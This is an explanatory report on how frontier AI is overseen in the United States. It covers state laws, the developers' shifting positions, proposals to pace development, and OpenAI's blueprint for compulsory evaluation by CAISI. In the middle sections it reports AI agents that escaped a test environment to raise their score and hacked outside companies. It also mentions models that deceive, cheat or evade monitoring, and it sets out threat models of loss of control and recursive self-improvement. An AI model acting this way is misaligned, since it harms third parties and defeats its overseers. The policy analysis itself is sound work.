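# How frontier AI should be overseen: regulator structure, pre-release review and the power to halt a model

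## What frontier AI oversight involves and which rules exist now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Oversight of frontier AI means that people outside the company that built such a model check the model, or check how the company manages the model's dangers. Sometimes they can also keep the model off the market. Until recently, developers in the United States did most of this work themselves, writing their own safety policies and deciding when a model was ready. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have written parts of these practices into law.

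The three states' laws address only extreme harms, under the term "catastrophic risk". The definition is nearly identical in California's law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring software, bad medical advice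 or the lawful activity of the federal government.

### One model, from training to withdrawal

In all three states, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that took in $2 billion last year would qualify if it now started to train such a model.

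During training there is little of the model to test, but an outsider could still ask what the company plans to build, how it guards the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and what finding would make it stop. A government could also require a licence for the training run. From January 1, 2027, a covered developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file in that state. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to identify the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not what the model can do. The regulator may ask for more information, but neither act gives it grounds to refuse a statement because the model looks dangerous. The penalty for not having a statement on file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and a covered developer is by definition a company that earned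 more than $500 million.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Staff may have it write code and run experiments well before the public hears of it. The three states define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so they cover internal use separately. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a covered developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer set that other schedule itself, while the New York State Senate made it subject to the regulator's agreement. Under either rule, an official reads the company's summary of its own assessment and cannot order the internal use to stop.

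Before releasing a model, the company tests it and may bring in an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or checks a developer's own risk assessment. This testing is called pre-release review. It is the last chance for an outsider to find a problem before the public has the model, so a power to withhold approval would naturally apply at this stage. The state laws leave room for outside testing, because handing a model over for evaluation does not count as deployment, but they do not require it. The developer must state how far third-party evaluators took part, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

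A covered developer must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. The developer can therefore publish the report and release the model at the same time, leaving people outside the company no time to object beforehand.

After release, outsiders learn about the model by using it, and officials learn from incident reports. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a category that includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises that risk. The limit is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A regulator with the power to suspend could order the company to withdraw the model. If the model runs only on servers the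 developer controls, the company can do this by shutting off access. If the company has published the weights, there are copies on machines it does not control, and an order to the company will not remove them.

### Finding out and stopping

Oversight includes several activities that people often confuse. Disclosure requires a company to publish or report what it knows, so its value depends on how thoroughly the company has investigated. In a compliance audit, an outsider examines the company's files to check whether it followed the law and its own safety policy. A technical evaluation tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them. Audits and evaluations can produce opposite results, because a company that faithfully follows a weak policy passes its audit even if its model is dangerous.

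Disclosure, audits and evaluations produce information, but acting on it requires a further power, which takes two main forms. Under approval power, the developer cannot release a model until the reviewer consents. Under suspension power, the developer may release the model and continue offering it until somebody orders otherwise. Delay and doubt therefore count against the developer under approval power but in its favour under suspension power. A slow or understaffed regulator holds up every model if approval is required, but almost none if it can only suspend them.

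A review can be compulsory without carrying the power to block a model, as in Illinois. From January 1, 2028, a covered developer there must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. If the auditor finds that the company skipped a bioweapons test promised in its own policy, the auditor must describe the deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General can then sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The lower figure is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. The model stays on sale throughout, because nothing in the act lets the auditor, the agency or the Attorney General take it down.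 However, the act leaves remedies under other laws intact, and a court might find separate grounds.

Audits also aren't timed to model releases, so a company could release a new model the week after one audit and wait most of a year for the next. The audit checks the company's conduct after the fact. It is still useful because the company has to publish what the auditor found, and the publicity may well hurt more than the fine.

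Anyone designing an oversight scheme therefore has to decide who regulates, whether review is compulsory, and who can halt a model. Deciding one of these does not settle the others. Illinois made an audit compulsory but gave nobody the power to halt a model. A legislature could instead leave all testing voluntary and let an agency suspend a model based on incident reports.

### The five state laws

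Three of the five state laws regulate developers. The other two, both Californian, regulate the people who check them.

| Law | Whom it covers | Start | Outside check on developers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | None compulsory | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 1, 2027 | None compulsory | None |
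| Illinois SB 315 | The same | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | None |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | State criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Optional | None |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registry due by January 1, 2029 | Rules for auditors, no duty to hire one | None |

California came first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026. The law requires each covered developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the weights, and how it manages risk from internal use.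 The company, not the state, sets the danger thresholds, and it may change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and directs incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The official digest, as reproduced by GovBuddy, lists a civil penalty that the Attorney General can pursue as enforcement, but no power to stop a release.

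Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 but objected that its duties lacked specificity. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closely into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law requires the same kind of framework, release report and internal-use summaries. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in Illinois. New York exempts accredited universities in the state for their academic research.

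New York stands out for its regulator. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is better known for supervising banks and insurers, and charges large developers for its running costs. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. These could make the disclosures much fuller over time. But this power covers only information, and the act contains no procedure for refusing or reversing a release.

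Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third such state law, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent audit. The requirements for release reports and incident reports begin when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, because it sets no later date for them. The framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

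The Illinois act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must have experience working with people who know frontier model safety. The report must cover the developer's compliance and internal controls, but the act does not require the auditor to test a model.

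California addressed who is competent to do such work in two laws it completed on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. Their work is closer to technical evaluation than the Illinois audit is. They may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, provided the fees don't depend on the findings. The agency can suspend or end an organization's designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and misstatements, but it can't suspend the AI model being assessed.

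The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) cannot be read to require a company to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in the state. The law instead gives companies a fairly mild legal incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 deals with auditors in general. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. A registered auditor may not seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on work where a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the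 audited company for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final version mentions only the period of the audit. Violations can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due a year before California must have its registry running.

### The federal position

Congress had passed no general statute on frontier models when Illinois acted in July 2026. The federal government instead had an executive order and voluntary testing agreements with developers. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Nine months earlier, Newsom had offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

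The federal party to those agreements is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its staff test frontier models for abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, with access that developers grant voluntarily. The New York and Illinois acts do not mention CAISI. State officials with legal powers therefore receive documents about a model, while the federal specialists who can test it have no statutory right to access it.

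A later federal law could preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. California and Illinois have similarly barred their own cities and counties from regulating frontier models. New York and Illinois have also planned for federal and state rules to apply at the same time. New York's office may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept compliance with a designated federal rule in place of compliance with its state act, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

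## What the leading developers agree on

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal law that goes further than the states have, requiring developers of the most capable models to test for severe dangers, accept outside assessment and report serious incidents. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also wants outside testing, voluntary at first and compulsory later. This agreement is only months old. In early 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held that transparency laws were the right place to start, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

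### How the positions changed

OpenAI has changed course more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. The agency would have had both approval and suspension powers, which is more than OpenAI asks for today.

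In 2024, the companies took sides on SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules on national security risks belonged with the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked for large changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After the legislature made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed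 its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In 2025 OpenAI moved further from its original proposal. In March it proposed to the White House that developers voluntarily share models with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. It argued that hundreds of separate state bills would slow American companies in their competition with China. In May Altman agreed with Senator Ted Cruz at a hearing that a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be "disastrous". In August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed a federal testing agreement or the European Union's code of practice.

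Anthropic asked for disclosure that same year. It backed SB 53, and Amodei publicly fought an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. He explained the preference for disclosure a year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), when he gave it up. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency would produce the evidence for a better-aimed law later. He adds that, politically, such measures "felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology.

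By June he thought both obstacles had gone. His main evidence was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had shown that frontier models pose real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wanted AI to be regulated like aircraft, with compulsory technical testing and a government able to block or reverse a release.

OpenAI shifted its position in two steps. In July, Altman proposed in the Financial Times an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Then on September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He cited the abilities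 of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and research in which AI agents completed tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the state bills it was now backing, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which overstates its support given the exemption it sought in 2025. The more important change is that OpenAI, which once wanted the federal government to protect it from state regulation, now wants states to agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism".

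### What OpenAI and Anthropic both want in law

The table compares Lehane's September post with Amodei's June essay, along with the state laws the two companies say they support.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Common federal testing requirements, in proportion to capability and risk | Compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three |
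| Published safety frameworks | Supports the California, New York and Illinois laws that require them | Supports the same three laws |
| Outside assessment | Independent technical assessments required by federal law | Testing by a government agency or by private bodies the government authorises |
| Incident reporting | Federal reporting rules, and prompt notice to any organisation whose systems a model breaks into | Prompt reports of incidents in the four risk areas |
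| Security of model weights | "Stronger cybersecurity protections" | Strong security standards for weights, with regular attempts to break in |
| Whistleblower protection | Through its support for SB 53 | Through its support for SB 53 |
| Rules for the largest developers only | A "handful of well-resourced laboratories" | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power |

The evidence of agreement is weakest for whistleblower protection. Neither Lehane's post nor Amodei's list of proposals for testing frontier models includes it. The only evidence is that both companies support a state law that includes it, and they also support that law for several other reasons.

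The two companies also draw the boundary differently, one by computing power and the other by capability. A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with little of it. A capability threshold would cover that model, but only after someone had tested it. A company could therefore fall under one law and not the other.

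The larger disagreement is over whether the government could block the release of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic's plan would give it that power, while OpenAI's would make evaluation compulsory without it.

### The letter and the essay on pacing

Over the summer, the leading developers also came to agree about the speed of development. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

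A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day, including senior executives, and the programmer Willison later recorded 1,324.

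The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary. They didn't ask for a slowdown to begin, or for a regulator with the power to order one. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was also conditional. OpenAI referred to some future point at which the world would need to pace AI, and to tools that the government, the labs and the open-source community would develop together.

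On September 12, Amodei said that point had arrived. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He argued that if this became full recursive self-improvement, it could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

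In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He wrote that an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

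His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with continuing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second step needs government help because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they work.

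### What the replies committed anyone to

Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need for pacing, and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. A day later he added that the companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no proposal. Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path, though the details needed work, and recalled his own plan for a standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

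Only Altman's reply contained a promise that someone could later check. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly notes that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. A company can also favour a slower pace but want to set that pace itself or agree it privately with its rivals, so a friendly reply does not necessarily signal support for a regulator.

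Embedded evaluators would see far more than testers who receive only a finished model. Amodei wants them to check training processes, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of internal risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors act for a public authority, however, whereas the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, with no legal power to stop a training run.

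Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by the end of November Anthropic had started working with its evaluators, and a voluntary accord at the White House had recommended similar steps across the industry. The access is already disputed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access the labs promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is one commentator's judgment, but it identifies a problem that goodwill alone won't solve, because evaluators may most need to see the material that competitors would most like to steal.

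In the same essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. OpenAI agrees in part. Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose a fixed limit.

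### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

On July 14 Google DeepMind's leader, Hassabis, published the fullest plan of the five. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The industry would provide most of its funding. The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, and test such models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

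Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, foreign and open-weight models included. This requirement amounts to approval power, but Hassabis doesn't say when it would start or who would decide that the tests were good enough. He is also vague about the power to halt a model after release. Labs would "work with" the body to fix critical vulnerabilities, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if one were deemed necessary.

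Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and rival labs before publishing his plan, and that he hoped the watchdog would be working before the end of the year. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), that the plan was "very compatible" with the ideas of Amodei and Altman. However, Amodei wants a power to block models from the beginning, while Hassabis wants the watchdog to earn that power through a voluntary period, during which developers could decline the tests.

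Microsoft once took one of the boldest positions, proposing in *Governing AI* (2023) that a new federal agency license highly capable models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has been less specific lately. He called the Hassabis plan important and said the aim was to encourage innovation and choice while avoiding "any one model drop that breaks the world", as quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In September he backed Amodei's independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. He also insisted that a handful of companies must not control the process. In these remarks he did not say whether Microsoft still wants a licensing agency or who should be able to halt a model.

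Musk has wanted some kind of oversight for years. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, told reporters after a Senate forum that September that the industry needed a referee, and backed SB 1047 in 2024. In July 2026 he described the Hassabis plan as a thoughtful framework and a good starting point. This record doesn't show whether xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, would accept compulsory review of its models or an order to withdraw one. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety group.

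According to Axios, Zuckerberg was writing a memo on regulation in July. His comments on the September essay are about the need for a slowdown and don't show whether Meta would accept a regulator, compulsory review or a power to halt models. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is a poor guide to its current position, because OpenAI also opposed the bill and has since changed its mind.

Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier developers train on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not answered the essay when The Indian Express collected the replies in mid-September. A week earlier he had said that AI labs were emphasising security dangers because they planned to sell cybersecurity products, but he is not reported to have said who, if anyone, should review or halt a model. Nvidia and Meta both signed the White House accord, which is voluntary and gives no agency the power to stop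 a release.

### Commercial and political motives

Others share Huang's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. At the time, the company was preparing to go public and reportedly telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading labs' request to coordinate "a cartel by any other name".

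Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes his plan realistic, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. But if all the leaders slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has served as an AI adviser to Donald Trump, says nothing prevents the labs from agreeing not to build superintelligence, and that making their restraint conditional on regulation will look like blackmail. He doesn't address competition law, which may well prevent such an agreement, though Altman evidently thinks the companies can do a lot without an exemption.

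Regulation could also protect large companies from small ones. As Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require. Lehane, Amodei and Hassabis all answer this by limiting their rules to frontier models. That spares ordinary startups but does less for a company about to catch up, which would face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

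Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a network of institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and people close to Amodei. Shared funders and friendships are a legitimate concern in a field this small, but they fall well short of control. A ban on financial ties, like the one in Illinois, would partly address that concern.

The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez accuses. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if training slowed, and Amodei also wants to restrict chip exports to China. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared models. Musk, who is more sympathetic, sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

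Politics gave the companies another reason to act. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Any company might prefer a regulator with written rules, and Hassabis made a similar point when he called the episode a wake-up call. After the elections, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and they have promised to act on AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers that expect a law therefore have good reason to help write it.

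The timing doesn't distinguish these motives from real alarm, because the new capabilities, the government's interventions and the share sales all came within a few months. The companies' sacrifices are somewhat better evidence, though they are small for companies of this size. OpenAI paused some training for a little over two weeks, and Altman said it would be "ill-advised" to go public this year given the concerns about safety. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until January, yet it released two frontier models in November, the month it joined the stock market, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

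Amodei's November position on liability is harder to attribute to self-interest. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says that a federal law should let states go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points.

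## OpenAI's proposal: compulsory evaluation without power to block

OpenAI wants federal officials to test the most capable models before the public can use them, but leave the final decision on release to each developer. It proposed this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint for a federal law that would also replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI published the blueprint in June 2026, three months before Lehane pressed Congress to act on it.

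According to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman urged lawmakers in Washington to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any rule requiring companies to get federal approval before a launch. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. OpenAI's plan would make this testing compulsory but would not require federal approval for a launch.

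### From building CAISI to releasing a model

Under the blueprint, Congress would first make CAISI a permanent institution with its own legal powers and funding. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. CAISI could hire quickly, offer competitive pay and use classified computers. National security agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

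Evaluation would become compulsory only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI gives no date for this and no test of readiness. If Congress were slow to fund the agency, the requirement might not start for years.

Once compulsory evaluation began, the developer of a covered model would have to submit it to CAISI before public release. CAISI's staff would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product customers would get. They could recommend mitigations but, in OpenAI's words, could "not approve or block deployments". The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. The law would also set thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, so that minor updates would not need one.

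Suppose CAISI's testers bypass a new model's filters, find that it gives useful help with making a pathogen, and recommend delaying release until the company fixes the filters. The company would comply with the scheme if it fixed them, but it would also comply if it released the model on schedule and published its reasons for disagreeing with CAISI.

CAISI would have to finish each evaluation within a time limit set by statute. If it missed the limit because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

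In a stronger provision, OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban unevaluated frontier systems from government-owned computers and devices. A model released after a missed deadline would therefore be barred from those machines until it was evaluated. However, OpenAI asks only that a system has undergone a recognised evaluation, not that it did well, so as written, the ban would not apply to a model that CAISI had evaluated and advised against releasing.

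### Checks between releases

An evaluation before public release comes too late for dangers that arise during internal deployment, including recursive self-improvement. OpenAI therefore also proposes periodic technical assessments for developers above certain capability thresholds. Independent organisations certified by CAISI would carry them out, using methods CAISI developed.

The first assessments would focus on progress towards recursive self-improvement, highly capable internal deployments, model security, and how well each developer monitors its own systems. Developers would share their measurements of self-improvement with CAISI, and the outside assessors would check them. OpenAI also wants a yearly compliance audit, separate from these assessments and similar to the one in Illinois.

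This would be a large improvement on the state laws, because an outsider would check directly instead of relying on the company's summary. If he found that AI agents were designing the next model while the company's monitoring system was broken, he would report it to CAISI. CAISI would inform policymakers and national security agencies and help them consider a response, but the blueprint gives nobody the power to order the company to switch the agents off.

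### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

A veto depends on reliable tests, and there is no accepted test for whether a model will escape human control or for how close AI systems are to building their own successors. An agency that had to approve or refuse models without such tests would probably block some safe ones and approve some dangerous ones, and its approval might reassure people who should stay worried. This is the best reason for OpenAI's advice to build up CAISI's skill and credibility first and then add responsibilities one at a time.

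This argument supports delaying a veto more than it supports never having one. Under the blueprint, compulsory evaluation begins only once CAISI is competent to do it, so the ban on blocking would apply to an agency assumed to have gained the skill it now lacks. OpenAI says CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, but doesn't say whether these could include a veto.

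OpenAI's second argument is that requiring approval would slow releases. Developers release models often and in small steps, and they learn from what users do with each one. Having to wait for approval would encourage them to save up changes for larger, less frequent releases, which are harder to test. It could also delay a version meant mainly to fix a safety flaw.

There is also a political reason for caution, because an official who can block a release has power over a company's income and over what the public may use. OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, who thinks that testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified channels, would keep the evaluation from becoming a licensing system. thezvi finds it hard to object to a time-limited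 evaluation that can't block a release, and thinks it would help the developers.

Without a veto, the scheme has to rely on publicity and liability. A company that ignored a federal warning would have to explain itself to customers and investors. If the model later contributed to a disaster, victims' lawyers could use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI wants the law to preserve liability for severe harms and to give companies no "blanket safe harbors".

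That could discipline a company a good deal, but OpenAI doesn't specify what standard of care a company must meet, who could sue, or whether complying with the scheme would help the company in court. Khan (2026) notes these gaps in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the blueprint's title. OpenAI also wants "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules but names no penalty. thezvi thinks that fines of a million dollars are far too small for companies of this size, and that even a billion dollars probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

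The deeper problem is that liability applies only after the harm. Khan finds the combination of disclosure and liability workable for most of the framework but calls it the weakest point for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. In October Altman defended a lighter approach than Anthropic's, arguing in an interview that the world must accept "some bad things" in return for AI's benefits. According to the Hungarian outlet 444.hu's *„A világnak el kell fogadnia”, hogy az AI előnyei érdekében* (2026), he was speaking of hacking, misuse and fraud, and he refused to accept catastrophic risks or a loss of control over AI. The compulsory evaluation targets those same unacceptable risks, so his argument does little to justify leaving out a veto.

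If an evaluation came back "flashing red", thezvi expects that the president and the security agencies would act with or without specific authority, and that the big developers would comply without a formal order. The administration asked for the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that same month and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. This makes the expectation plausible, since officials can evidently hold up a model without a statutory veto. But an informal hold has no published criteria, deadline or appeal, so it suits OpenAI poorly, given that the company asks Congress for "regulatory certainty".

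### Undefined terms and missing measurements

Khan examined what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. She found that much of the blueprint depends on things that do not yet exist.

One gap in OpenAI's proposal is that it never defines "severe risk", the term it uses to set what companies must evaluate and which employee warnings deserve protection. Khan compares the related term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, that law still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

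OpenAI has a partial answer to this. It names the main dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement) and wants Congress to build on the state laws, which already define catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. Congress could copy that definition, but it would not help with recursive self-improvement, which is a process rather than an injury. A company could automate half of its research without harming anyone, and the blueprint contains no figure for how much automation would count as severe.

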